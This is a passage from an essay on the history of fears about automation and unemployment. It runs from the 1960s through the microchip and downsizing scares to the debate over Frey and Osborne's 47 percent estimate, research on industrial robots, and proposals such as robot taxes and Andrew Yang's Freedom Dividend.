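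The rest of the dispute was not settled. Unemployment fell to the 4 percent that the Council had predicted, but the war was adding to demand by then, so nobody could tell whether the tax cut alone would have been enough. The Commission was already warning of inflationary pressure at that level, and by late 1966 many unions were winning pay rises far above the government's guideline of 3.2 percent. Killingsworth underestimated, though perhaps only slightly, how far unemployment could fall before prices became a serious worry.

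A war boom could not have refuted the Ad Hoc Committee either, since its members had said military spending was hiding the problem. The improvement before the war is much harder to reconcile with their argument, because they had expected almost no new private jobs and had described the 5.5 percent unemployment rate as a floor that looked stable only because people had given up searching for work.

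The alarm was closer to right about workers with little education. Even in 1964, a good year, unemployment was 9.8 percent among non-white workers and 4.6 percent among whites. Akst cites later estimates that the median inflation-adjusted earnings of men without a high school diploma fell by 66 percent between 1969 and 2009. Trade, technology and competition from new workers all contributed, but economists have not agreed on how much each did.

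This alarm faded as people found jobs, whereas the excitement over Technocracy had collapsed when unemployment was at its worst. Attention also shifted to other subjects. Daniel Bell later called the fully automated economy a social-science fiction of the early 1960s, and noted that by the end of the decade writers had turned from endless plenty to a fragile planet running out of resources. The next big worry was the environment, which Anthony Downs used to illustrate his issue-attention cycle.

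### The guaranteed income after automation

Congress did not adopt the Commission's main proposals, which also included free public education for two years beyond high school. Bunk blames "economic shifts and political caution". Low unemployment removed the urgency from the plan for public jobs, and Congress did not fund such a programme until 1971, after unemployment had risen again.

The idea of a guaranteed income did better once its supporters argued for it on grounds other than job losses from automation. A strategy paper from SDS (1966) proposed signing up every poor person who was entitled to welfare, in the hope that the resulting crisis in local budgets would force the federal government to guarantee a minimum income. Friedman wanted his negative income tax because it would give the poor cash without interfering in markets.

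In August 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed the Family Assistance Plan, which would have paid $1,600 a year to a family of four with no other income and reduced the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $720. The amount was close to Friedman's $1,500. Nixon presented the plan as welfare reform that would encourage people to work, and denied that it was a guaranteed income. The House passed it in 1970, but the Senate did not. In 1972 Congress enacted a federal income floor, but only for people who were old, blind or disabled.

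## 1978 to 2000: microchips, downsizing and The End of Work

The next alarm began in Britain on 31 March 1978, when the BBC broadcast a documentary about the microprocessor, a computer on one small silicon chip. *Now the Chips are Down* (Goldwyn, 1978) showed a machine that read aloud to a blind man, a driverless tractor and a warehouse that needed no staff. A chip that cost less than £5 could do the work of a giant computer from a few years before. Goldwyn expected it to destroy millions of jobs and asked why nobody was talking about it.

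Barrie Sherman, research director of ASTMS, a union for scientific, technical and managerial staff, was a guest in the programme's closing debate. That May the union's researchers predicted five million unemployed by the mid-1990s, even if the government did everything possible to expand the economy. Harman's socialist pamphlet *Is a Machine After Your Job?* collected this forecast and others like it from the newspapers. In 1979 Sherman and the union's leader, Clive Jenkins, brought the date forward to 1990 in their book *The Collapse of Work*. Researchers for a Government of Canada (1979) study adjusted the figure for Canada's population and got 2.5 million unemployed. The union recruited in the offices that the chip was about to reach, so its warning also gave workers a reason to join. But the research head of another white-collar union, APEX, said that judging the chip by lost jobs was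 like judging the wheel by road accidents.

James Callaghan's Labour government responded quickly. In June, according to Hansard (1978), the record of Parliament, Callaghan announced that the Central Policy Review Staff, the government's think tank, would lead work on the social and employment effects of microelectronics. Its report reached ministers, employers and unions on 6 December. The think tank said that forecasts of 3 to 5 million unemployed underestimated the new markets the technology would create. Five days later John Golding, an employment minister, told MPs in a written answer in Hansard that nobody could say how many jobs microelectronics would destroy or create. By the end of the month the government had committed more than £400 million to spreading the technology.

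Harman replied by counting the new jobs that were expected. Britain's state-backed chip maker planned to employ 4,000 people in the country, and the BBC programme had estimated that a fully computerised Britain would need 60,000 software engineers. Together they would replace about 2 percent of three million lost jobs. His count left out jobs that might arise as chips made other things cheaper, but he argued that wages, investment and world trade were all growing too slowly for people to buy much more.

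British unemployment passed three million in 1982, but most of the rise came from a deep recession in which high interest rates and a strong pound hurt manufacturers. Jenkins and Sherman had expected five million unemployed by 1990, but the figure that year was under two million.

### Leontief and the horses

The most eminent economist to share the worry was Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize for his method of tracing what each industry buys from the others. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, argued that Americans had long absorbed labour-saving machines by working less. The average factory week fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but it was still 41.8 hours in 1977, although machines had kept improving. Investment would create some jobs, but each one cost more than before. One of Leontief's researchers visited a new copper smelter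 that cost $450 million and ran with fewer than fifty workers per shift.

In a 1983 talk to the National Academy of Engineering, reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), Leontief compared workers with the horses that tractors had replaced. He used the comparison to argue against wage cuts, whereas the critic who imagined a commission of horses in 1966 had used it to mock complacency. A farmer could put off buying a tractor by feeding the horses less, but tractors went on improving and the feed could be cut only so far. If a worker costs $20 an hour and a machine can do the job for $16, accepting $15 saves the job for now. But if the machine gets 5 percent cheaper each year, it will cost $14.44 after two years, and the worker will lose the job.

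Leontief proposed sharing the remaining work through shorter hours and topping up wages with government transfers. He warned against raising hourly pay to compensate, because that would give employers another reason to buy machines. He thought people could obtain such a policy because, unlike horses, they could vote.

The comparison depends on how far people resemble horses. A farm horse provided little except muscle, and had no other work to move to when engines supplied it more cheaply. Leontief accepted that people could move into services, which were growing fast, but he expected computers to spread there too. Once services made up 60, 70 or 90 percent of output, he said, the shift would slow and job losses would outweigh it. Since he gave no date, high employment in any particular decade could not prove him wrong.

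In 1983 Leontief wrote that the "specter of technological unemployment" was back and would probably not retreat this time, but his own research did not show the problem arriving soon. He and Faye Duchin built a model of the American economy that covered 89 sectors and 53 occupations, according to Hagemann in *Leontief and his German period*. It included the workers needed to build the new machines, whom many forecasts left out. *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, a 1984 chapter by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports their result that computers were unlikely to cause significant unemployment before 2000, provided that workers could move into the jobs that needed them.

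Conversable Economist finds that Leontief was wrong to expect unemployment to rise from one business cycle to the next, but right to worry about who would receive the income. Leontief described an Iowa farm family that lived better than its parents on fewer hours because it owned the machines. Around nine in ten of the neighbouring families had left farming by then, which suggests the transition was much more painful than he said.

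### Why 1982 caused less alarm than 1962

American unemployment stayed above 10 percent from September 1982 to June 1983, about twice the rate in 1964, when Congress created a commission on automation. Experts took up automation again. *Scientific American* devoted its September 1982 issue to the mechanisation of work, and the *New York Times* ran an article headed "A Robot Is After Your Job", according to Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of technology. *The future of work* (1982), an article published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reported that the number of factory robots grew nearly fourfold between 1979 and 1981. But this time Congress relied on staff studies instead of creating a commission, and Küsters and Schneider's search of economics journals found no surge of interest in the 1980s like that of the 1930s.

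Akst suggests in passing, without evidence, that most people blamed Japanese imports for the economic troubles of the 1970s and 1980s. A *Los Angeles Times* poll from May 1983, reported in the Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1983), gives this some support. In it, 60 percent of Americans wanted new trade barriers against Japan. Even people who had bought two or more Japanese products in the past three years favoured tariffs, by 55 to 39 percent.

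Foreign competition also changed the debate about automation. GAO's *Advances In Automation Prompt Concern Over Increased U.S. Unemployment* (1982) described the view that automation would bring back jobs lost to imports by letting American factories cut their prices and regain customers. This view had hardly featured in the 1960s, when American firms had few serious rivals. The Office of Technology Assessment made a similar argument about the car industry, though it expected total employment there to fall anyway. Unions that feared both robots and imports faced a hard choice, since opposing robots might help foreign carmakers such as Toyota.

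But imports are not a full explanation. The *Los Angeles Times* poll asked about tariffs, and people can want tariffs without thinking that Japan caused the recession. Other polling suggests that many people blamed the government. According to Auxier, half of Americans told Gallup in September 1982 that high unemployment and budget deficits showed that President Ronald Reagan's economic programme had failed, while 43 percent thought it needed more time. Neither poll offered machines as an answer. Car makers cut about 300,000 jobs between 1978 and 1982. Even if Japan had caused all of those losses, they would account for only a small part of the rise of more than four million in the number of unemployed since 1979.

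The recession also had a well-known cause unrelated to technology. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates very high to stop inflation, and builders and manufacturers lost customers as a result. By the early 1960s, output had recovered from two recessions but unemployment had stayed high each time, so people looked for a change in the economy that could explain it. In 1982, by contrast, the recovery had not yet begun. When it came, unemployment fell to just over 7 percent by the end of 1984. Productivity had also grown slowly since 1973, which is hard to reconcile with machines displacing large numbers of workers.

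The number of robots was small too. The Cato Institute's *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?* cites a 1983 Upjohn Institute forecast that the country would have 50,000 to 100,000 industrial robots by 1990, at a net cost of about 100,000 jobs, which is less than 1 percent of the 10.7 million people who were out of work in 1982. The paper also argues that displaced workers stayed unemployed because they held out for wages above the competitive rate. This may describe some steelworkers and car workers, but it hardly applies to people in towns where nobody was hiring.

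The auditors found very little information about what had happened to people who had lost their jobs to computers. Their best evidence was a study of 44 out of more than 1,000 New York typesetters, many of whom had struggled to find work that paid as well or used their skills. The auditors cited official projections that employment would grow by 23 to 31 percent between 1978 and 1990 and that unemployment would be between 4 and 6 percent, but they called the long-run effect of automation unknown. Employment grew by about 24 percent, and unemployment was 5.6 percent in 1990, though it had been far higher for much of the 1980s.

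### A recovery without jobs

The recession of 1990 and 1991 was mild by comparison, but employment was unusually slow to recover. Output began to grow again in the spring of 1991, yet a year later employers had no more people on their payrolls, and unemployment kept rising until it reached 7.8 percent in June 1992. Journalists called this a jobless recovery. People asked again, as they had in the mid-1930s and the early 1960s, why firms that were selling more did not need more staff.

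The downturn of the early 1990s hit office workers and managers harder than earlier recessions had. IBM, which had long avoided layoffs, shrank from about 400,000 employees in the mid-1980s to about 220,000 in 1994. Sears announced 50,000 job cuts in January 1993. Executives called some of this "re-engineering", a new term that Michael Hammer, a former computer science professor, and the consultant James Champy made famous in their 1993 book *Reengineering the Corporation*.

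Hammer's favourite example was Ford. The more than 500 people in its North American accounts payable department spent most of their time finding out why an order, a delivery note and an invoice did not agree. Ford stopped using invoices. Instead, a buyer entered each order in a database, a clerk on the loading dock checked the delivery against it, and the computer sent the payment. The department needed 75 percent fewer people. The savings came from redesigning the work around the computer, whereas most companies, Hammer complained, used computers only to do the existing work faster. A count of jobs lost to computers would therefore depend on whether it included jobs lost to this kind of redesign.

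### Rifkin's argument

Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who had campaigned against genetic engineering, turned these cases into a general theory in *The End of Work* (1995). Robert Heilbroner, who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, wrote the foreword.

Rifkin argued that earlier generations of displaced workers could always move to another sector. When tractors replaced farm workers, factories were hiring, and when factories automated, people moved into services. Now, he argued, computers were reducing the need for labour in all three sectors at once. The only growing sector was knowledge work, which would employ a small elite of engineers, analysts and managers. Everyone else would compete for fewer jobs at lower pay, and the middle class would shrink. Boggs had made a similar argument about Detroit in 1963, but Rifkin applied it to the whole world.

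In *The End of Work*, Jeremy Rifkin estimated that machines could replace more than 90 million of the 124 million jobs in the American labour force. He also cited studies predicting that the first stage of re-engineering alone would eliminate up to 25 million of about 90 million private-sector jobs. The first estimate has no date and describes what machines could do, while the second is a forecast that events could test.

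Rifkin proposed a shorter working week and a larger "third sector" of voluntary and community organisations. The government would pay unemployed people a "social wage" to work in them, funded by cutting military spending and taxing nonessential goods. The National Commission of 1966 had proposed a similar scheme for people employers did not hire, but Rifkin thought a large part of the population would need it.

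Economists objected that the productivity figures did not support Rifkin's argument. If computers were replacing people faster than earlier machines had, output per hour should have been rising unusually fast. Instead, it had grown by about 1.5 percent a year since 1973, roughly half the rate of the previous quarter-century. Robert Solow, who had sat on the National Commission, had joked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Rifkin could fairly reply that the gains were only just arriving, but then computers could not already be the main cause of two decades of disappointing wages.

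Paul Krugman made a more basic objection in *The Accidental Theorist* (1997), a review of another book about the danger of producing too much. He imagined an economy in which 120 million people make only hot dogs and buns, which consumers always eat together. Each hot dog and each bun takes two days of work, so the country makes 30 million of each per day. Then a new method halves the labour needed to make a hot dog. If people eat more, 40 million workers can make 40 million hot dogs and the other 80 million can make the buns. Total employment has not changed, but the hot dog industry has lost 20 million jobs, and a reporter who visited only that industry would describe a catastrophe.

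The example works because people buy a third more than before and because hot dog makers can learn to bake. Krugman relied on the Federal Reserve to keep spending high enough. Rifkin claimed that machines would reach the bakeries too. If the labour in a bun also halved, the same 120 million people would make 60 million hot dogs and 60 million buns, and would keep their jobs as long as consumers wanted twice as much as at the start. The two men disagreed partly about whether people would run out of things to buy, as Heilbroner and Herbert Simon had in the 1960s, and partly about whether machines would leave anything for people to do.

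### The downsizing series

Public anxiety in America peaked in early 1996, after more than three years of falling unemployment. In January AT&T announced that it would cut 40,000 jobs. In February *Newsweek* put chief executives on its cover under the words "Corporate Killers", and Pat Buchanan won the New Hampshire Republican primary while attacking big companies for moving jobs abroad. In March the *New York Times* ran a seven-part series, "The Downsizing of America".

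The series opened with the estimate that employers had eliminated more than 43 million jobs since 1979, though its reporters added that the economy had gained about 27 million jobs overall. The 43 million includes jobs lost whenever a shop closed or a factory moved, and equals about 2.5 percent of all jobs a year. The reporters had stronger evidence about what happened to workers. In a third of households somebody had lost a job since 1980, and only about 35 percent of laid-off full-time workers had found new jobs that paid as well or better.

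President Bill Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers answered in April that the economy had added 8.5 million jobs since January 1993, and that about two-thirds of the recent growth in full-time work was in kinds of jobs that paid more than the median. Hamburger stands were therefore not the main source of new work, though the figures did not measure what each new job paid, and even well-paid occupations include some badly paid jobs.

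Labour economists found some basis for the worry. Henry Farber of Princeton, using government surveys of people who had lost jobs, concluded in 1997 that the rate of job loss had risen in the first half of the 1990s despite the recovery, and that better-educated workers were less protected than before. Among men aged 45 to 54, the median time with their current employer also fell, from 12.8 years in 1983 to 9.5 in 2000. For workers as a whole it changed much less, partly because women were staying in jobs longer. The readers and editors of national newspapers included many middle-aged men who worked in offices, which may help to explain why the subject got so much coverage.

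Fear of losing a job grew while the job market improved. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1997 that in 1991, near the bottom of the recession, 25 percent of workers at large firms feared being laid off, and that by 1996 the share had risen to 46 percent. He thought this fear explained why wages were rising so slowly.

In 1996, people blamed downsizing on foreign trade, shareholders and executives who collected bonuses after layoffs, as well as on machines. The downsizing scare is therefore a weaker example of alarm about technology than the scares of 1932 or 1964, even though more households had direct experience of what it described.

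### Europe

The argument lasted longer in Europe. Unemployment in the European Union was still about 10 percent in 1997, while the American rate had dropped below 5 percent. Rifkin's book had a large audience in Europe, and the former French prime minister Michel Rocard wrote a preface to the French edition. Viviane Forrester, a novelist and critic, sold hundreds of thousands of copies of *L'horreur économique* (1996), in which she accused politicians of pretending that full employment would return even though employers no longer needed most people.

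France then tried the shorter working week that Leontief and Rifkin had both recommended. In 1998 its parliament cut the legal week from 39 hours to 35, starting in 2000 for larger firms. Most workers kept their monthly pay, which raised the cost of an hour's work, as Leontief had feared, but the government offset part of the increase by lowering employers' payroll taxes.

American companies had spent more on computers than European ones, yet American unemployment was half as high, which is evidence against machines as the main cause of Europe's unemployment. The explanation has to include things that differed between the two continents, such as interest rates, the cost of hiring and the rules on dismissal. West Germany in the 1960s had also been short of labour even as its productivity rose fast.

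### The boom and Rifkin's forecasts

In the United States the alarm ended in the longest expansion the country had yet had.

| Year | What was happening | Unemployment | People in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | The jobless recovery | 7.5 percent | 118.5 million |
| 1995 | Rifkin publishes *The End of Work* | 5.6 percent | 124.9 million |
| 1996 | The *New York Times* downsizing series | 5.4 percent | 126.7 million |
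| 2000 | The last full year of the boom | 4.0 percent | 136.9 million |

Productivity growth sped up at the same time, to between 2.5 and 3 percent a year after 1995, largely because computers had finally begun to make workers more productive. If faster technical progress meant fewer jobs, unemployment should have risen, but it fell. By Kaplan's arithmetic from the 1930s, output had to grow by roughly 4 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising, given the growth of the labour force. Output grew slightly faster than that because consumers and companies were spending so freely.

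By the end of the 1990s, newspapers were writing about internet fortunes and shortages of programmers. A reviewer of Bix's history of the debate, published in 2000, wrote that many Americans had forgotten the subject and that the long boom "has suppressed" it. The word fits because companies were still using machines to cut labour costs, but people who lost one job could now usually find another.

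Rifkin's testable forecast, that American private employers would lose up to 25 million jobs, failed. They added about 13 million between 1995 and 2000. Worldwide unemployment did not rise as Rifkin expected either. According to the International Labour Organization, it was between 5 and 6 percent in 2019, much as it had been in the mid-1990s. Factory jobs were among those Rifkin thought most exposed, but American factories employed about 17 million people in both 1995 and 2000.

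The country lost 6.3 million factory jobs, or 36 percent, between January 1990 and January 2010, according to Akst, and nearly all of that loss came after 2000. Rifkin was right that factories would need far fewer workers, but imports from China account for a good part of the decline. Akst also cites the economist David Autor's finding that technology had made the job market hourglass-shaped, with more work in fields such as finance and food service and less in between. This finding supports Rifkin's forecast of a shrinking middle better than anything that had happened by 2000.

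James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, later tested the central claim by tracking narrowly defined occupations from 1980 onwards. He reported in 2016 that occupations that used computers more had grown faster, even when the work was routine. They grew partly by taking work from other occupations. Pay within them also became more unequal, because new skills were costly to learn and only some workers acquired them.

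## 2011 to 2019: robots and the 47 percent estimate

The recession that accompanied the 2008 financial crisis officially ended in June 2009, but American unemployment kept rising, reaching 10 percent that October, and was still close to 9 percent two years later. Output, corporate profits and spending on equipment and software recovered much sooner than payrolls, which did not regain their early 2008 level until 2014. It was the third jobless recovery in a row, after those of 1991 and 2001. In October 2011, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered an explanation in a short e-book, *Race Against the Machine*. They argued that computers were improving faster than workers, firms and institutions could adapt, so companies with growing sales bought machines instead of hiring people.

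Brynjolfsson and McAfee were more hopeful than Rifkin had been in 1995. They wanted better-paid teachers, lower payroll taxes and more new businesses, so that people could work with machines instead of competing against them.

Two demonstrations made their claim easy to believe. In October 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Six years earlier, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something no programmer could reduce to rules. In February 2011 IBM's Watson, a computer that answered questions phrased in ordinary English, beat two champions of the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* People had assumed that computers could take over only routine work, and neither driving nor trivia looked routine.

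Economists could object, as they had to Rifkin, that productivity was growing too slowly for this to be true. Output per hour rose by less than 1 percent a year between 2010 and 2016. Weak demand after the housing crash explained the slow hiring at least as well. The idea that computers had started to do non-routine work still survived the recovery, because it was also a claim about the future.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

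Frey and Osborne (2013), an economist and a machine learning specialist at Oxford, estimated in *The Future of Employment* that about 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation.

Frey and Osborne started from O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. It gave them 702 occupations, which together had 138 million jobs. At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine-learning researchers read the descriptions of the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They gave 37 of these a 1, meaning they thought the best existing equipment, with enough data, could do all of the occupation's tasks, and the other 33 a 0.

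Next they chose nine O\*NET scores to represent what machines did badly. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creative intelligence. Perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence.

A statistical classifier then looked for the pattern that linked these nine scores to the 70 labels. It gave every occupation a number f, which was similar for occupations with similar scores, and converted it into a probability:

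P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

Frey and Osborne classed occupations with an estimated probability of automation of 0.7 or above as high-risk, and those below 0.3 as low-risk. The high-risk group had 47 percent of US jobs, or about 65 million, the middle group had 19 percent and the low-risk group had 33 percent.

To test the classifier, they trained it on half of the 70 occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled as at risk and one labelled as not at risk, it ranked them correctly about 89 times in 100. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that, across all 70 occupations, the classifier identified 30 of the 37 labelled as at risk (81 percent) and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 33.

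These are good scores, but they measure agreement with the workshop's judgments. If the researchers in Oxford were wrong about what computers could do, an accurate classifier would extend their mistake to all 702 occupations.

### From "at risk" to "will be lost"

Frey and Osborne's 47 percent was not a forecast of unemployment, or even of a fall in employment. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and their only time frame was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They ignored future wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect whether a firm buys a machine that could do the job. They also looked only at jobs that existed in 2010, which excluded any work that new technology might create.

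Frey and Osborne's own wording sometimes went further. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, point to a sentence that called high-probability occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

Many readers took the figure as a forecast. In 2015 the BBC published an online calculator that showed people the chance of a robot taking their job. The Bank of England's chief economist used the same method to suggest that 15 million British jobs could be at risk, and headlines said that robots threatened them. Even specialists misquoted the figure. In an otherwise careful article checking such claims, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) described it as a forecast that the number of jobs would fall by 47 percent in twenty years.

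Researchers had cited the paper more than 4,100 times by August 2019. Some applied the American probabilities to the job mix of other countries and got 40 percent for Australia, 69 percent for India and 77 percent for China. These figures rest on the assumptions that a clerk in Chengdu does the same work as one in Chicago, and that employers in both cities would find the same machine worth buying. Ten years after the paper came out, Frey told the New Statesman that he had not expected so much attention. The paper was his first published work as a postdoctoral researcher.

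### Nine percent or 47 percent

Coelli and Borland, two economists at the University of Melbourne, examined each stage of the method and found the most problems in the first, the workshop. It had labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, though O\*NET's list of their tasks includes interviewing staff and advising managers. The experts had also been told to assume that enough data would be available, which left out the work of gathering it. Of the 13 non-routine mental occupations that the workshop judged automatable, 12 involve at least an average amount of information gathering. Coelli and Borland also suspected that machine-learning researchers overrate machine learning, as surgeons have overrated their own operations.

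A second criticism was that the estimate treated each occupation as a whole. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn pointed out in a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but according to an international survey of what people did at work, only 24 percent of these clerks could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Arntz and colleagues therefore estimated the risk for individual workers from the tasks they reported, and put 9 percent of American workers at high risk. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, gives a range of 9 to 14 percent for studies that allow for such differences.

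*The Future of Employment Revisited* (Stephany and Lorenz, 2021) found a more mundane reason for the gap between the two estimates. Most people who compared them had concluded that looking at tasks removed the exaggeration. Stephany and Lorenz asked 35 Austrian experts, from industry as well as machine learning, whether algorithms or robots would replace a significant part of the characteristic tasks of 100 common occupations within ten years. They then analysed the answers in two ways.

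In the first version, they kept only the occupations on which at least three-quarters of the experts agreed, and recorded the majority view as yes or no. About 76 percent of the experts said yes for taxi drivers, so taxi drivers were coded as 1, the same as bookkeeping clerks, on whom nearly all the experts agreed. A model trained only on ones and zeros tends to give probabilities near one or zero, which puts many workers above 0.7. In the second version, they used the share of experts who said yes, so taxi drivers were coded as 0.76. The predicted probabilities then clustered around the middle, and few workers were above 0.7.

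Frey and Osborne had used the first kind of model and Arntz and colleagues the second. Stephany and Lorenz concluded that the choice of model explained most of the gap between 47 and 9 percent, and that differences in tasks within an occupation explained little. Their expert panel was small and their question was about partial change, so the result does not show that 9 percent is too low or 47 percent too high. But the two models ranked occupations in nearly the same order, with clerical work most exposed and teaching and health care among the least. The experts' opinions were much more informative about which jobs were more exposed than about how many people would lose their jobs.

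### The flagged occupations afterwards

By the end of the decade, economists could compare the predictions with actual employment. In 2022, BLS published a study of 27 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had used as examples. Employment in these occupations grew 7.5 percent, from 31.2 million jobs in 2008 to 33.5 million in 2018, slightly faster than employment as a whole. The table lists some of them with Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

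| Occupation | Probability of automation | Jobs in 2008 | Jobs in 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 342,000 | 168,000 | −51 percent |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | 3,550,000 | 3,649,000 | +3 percent |
| Retail salespeople | 0.92 | 4,489,000 | 4,511,000 | 0 percent |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | 1,798,000 | 1,959,000 | +9 percent |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | 427,000 | 250,000 | −41 percent |
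| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 51,000 | 76,000 | +49 percent |
| All jobs | | 150.9 million | 161.0 million | +7 percent |

Telemarketing jobs declined as predicted, but the decline began before 2008, when nobody was using machine learning to sell by phone. Some of the drop in programmers is due to classification, because the official category leaves out software developers, whose numbers grew.

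If 47 percent of jobs had been on course to vanish within two decades, the occupations concerned would have been shrinking quickly. An occupation that shrinks by about 25 percent a decade loses 44 percent of its jobs in twenty years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that between 1999 and 2018, only 9 percent of jobs were in occupations that shrank that fast.

Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations by risk held up somewhat better than their 47 percent estimate. Across 21 countries, Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, found that employment grew by 6 percent over about a decade in high-risk occupations and by 18 percent in low-risk ones. The link was weak in the United States, according to *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally defends new technology. It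 reports a correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's risk score and its job losses from 2013 to 2021, so the scores account for about 7 percent of the variation in job losses. Employment of insurance underwriters, one of the highest-risk occupations, grew by 16.4 percent, while employment of recreational therapists, at the other end of the list, declined by 8.9 percent.

Coelli and Borland found that the classifier's scores predicted changes in American employment from 2013 to 2018 no better than the older practice of sorting jobs by how routine they are. Economists could already have said in 2013 that routine jobs would grow more slowly.

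None of this proves that Frey and Osborne were wrong about what machines would eventually be able to do, and two decades from 2013 do not end until 2033. Handel (2026), in *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, contrasts the idea of mass job loss with official employment projections, but these are also forecasts and rest mostly on past trends. The job growth of the 2010s is firmer evidence, and it shows that the losses had not started when the alarm was at its height.

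### What industrial robots did

Economists had better data on industrial robots, the programmable arms that weld and paint cars, because firms had been installing them for decades. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied American local labour markets from 1990 to 2007. They could not simply compare job losses with robot purchases, because losing jobs might itself lead a town's firms to buy fewer robots, or more. Instead, they calculated each area's exposure from its existing industries and how fast those industries were adopting robots in Europe. An area full of car plants counted as highly exposed, however many robots its own factories bought.

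Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in a 2017 working paper that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers in the period they studied and had just under 200 million people of working age, so the estimate implies a loss of 360,000 to 670,000 jobs. The published version put the effect at about 0.2 points. If 60 percent of people work, there are about 1,670 people for every thousand workers, and 0.2 percent of 1,670 is 3.3. This is the origin of the claim that each robot replaced 3.3 workers, which Frey repeats in *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

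This is some of the best evidence of technological unemployment in any of the alarms, because it covers jobs lost across a whole local economy, including at the shops and suppliers that depended on the factory. But even the higher total is only about a tenth of the 6.3 million factory jobs the country lost between 1990 and 2010, so robots could do great harm in parts of Michigan while making little difference to the national unemployment rate. The result may not hold elsewhere. In Germany, which had many more robots per worker, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced factory jobs but new service jobs made up for the loss.

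*Technology and jobs* (Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos, 2022) reviewed 127 studies published between 1988 and 2021 on how technology had affected work in rich countries since the 1980s. It sorted the findings by whether technology replaced workers, created new jobs directly connected with it, or raised real incomes and so increased demand. The income effect is close to Say's theory of compensation. For both robots and computers, more studies supported the two job-creating effects than supported replacement. Those who lost out were usually low-skilled, production and manufacturing workers. Hötte and colleagues concluded that the fear of widespread unemployment had no empirical basis, "at least so far".

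Hötte and colleagues counted studies and did not add up jobs, so a study that found a large loss counted the same as one that found a small gain. They also accepted a rise in productivity as support for the income effect, even if no one had shown that the money reached customers and led to hiring. The studies that measured technology by productivity pointed, on balance, to a net loss of jobs. Hötte and colleagues were careful not to claim that technology raises employment overall.

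### Robot taxes and Andrew Yang

Official opinion was divided. In December 2016 Barack Obama's White House published a report on AI and the economy that quoted both the 9 and the 47 percent estimates. Three months later Donald Trump's Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that AI job losses were 50 to 100 years away and "not even on our radar screen". Trump had campaigned against imports and immigration rather than machines, but job losses to machines may have helped elect him. Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that his gains over the previous Republican candidate were larger in places where robots had affected manufacturing more.

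The idea of a robot tax returned in February 2017, when Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued that a robot that replaces a factory worker earning $50,000 should be taxed about as much as the worker was. He wanted the tax to slow automation and fund jobs in teaching and care for the elderly. In the same week, the European Parliament voted on rules for robots and rejected a proposal to tax them. A robot tax involved the same trade-off as the machine taxes of the 1930s, and robots were also hard to define. A welding arm is plainly a robot, but it is hard to say whether accounting software is one, though it might replace more people.

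Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, went further in September 2019 while running for the Democratic presidential nomination. He proposed requiring companies to get a permit for any increase in automation that displaced workers, much as the industry codes of 1933 had required approval for new machinery. Large firms would also have paid five years of payroll taxes for each job they eliminated. De Blasio left the race later that month.

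Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who had never held office, built his presidential campaign on automation. He told voters that it had already destroyed millions of factory jobs in the states that elected Trump, and that truck drivers, cashiers and call-centre workers would be next. He proposed a "Freedom Dividend" of $1,000 a month for every adult, which would have cost nearly $3 trillion a year before any savings. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution had asked for much the same thing in 1964 without naming an amount. In a televised debate in October 2019, Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that the main reason for the lost factory jobs was bad trade policy. The robot studies favour Warren's account of past job losses, but Yang's case rested mainly on future ones.

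Yang won about 3 percent of the vote in the New Hampshire primary in February 2020 and withdrew that night. His campaign had outlasted those of several senators and governors, which shows that the issue had a committed following, but few Democrats chose their candidate because of it.

Frey cites a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which 85 percent of Americans favoured restricting robots to dangerous work. Such a restriction would have outlawed most of the machines in American factories, and 85 percent of people are unlikely to have wanted that. Respondents probably agreed with the sentiment because the question did not mention higher prices.

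### Newspapers and polls after 2016

Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia*, used software to sort by topic 10,089 articles on AI and automation published in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* between 1985 and 2020. Work was the most prominent topic. Its coverage rose strongly from 2013, reached 383 articles in 2016, and then declined. The count is a rough guide to alarm because the topic also included articles about start-ups and investment, and two national newspapers may not resemble the rest of the press.

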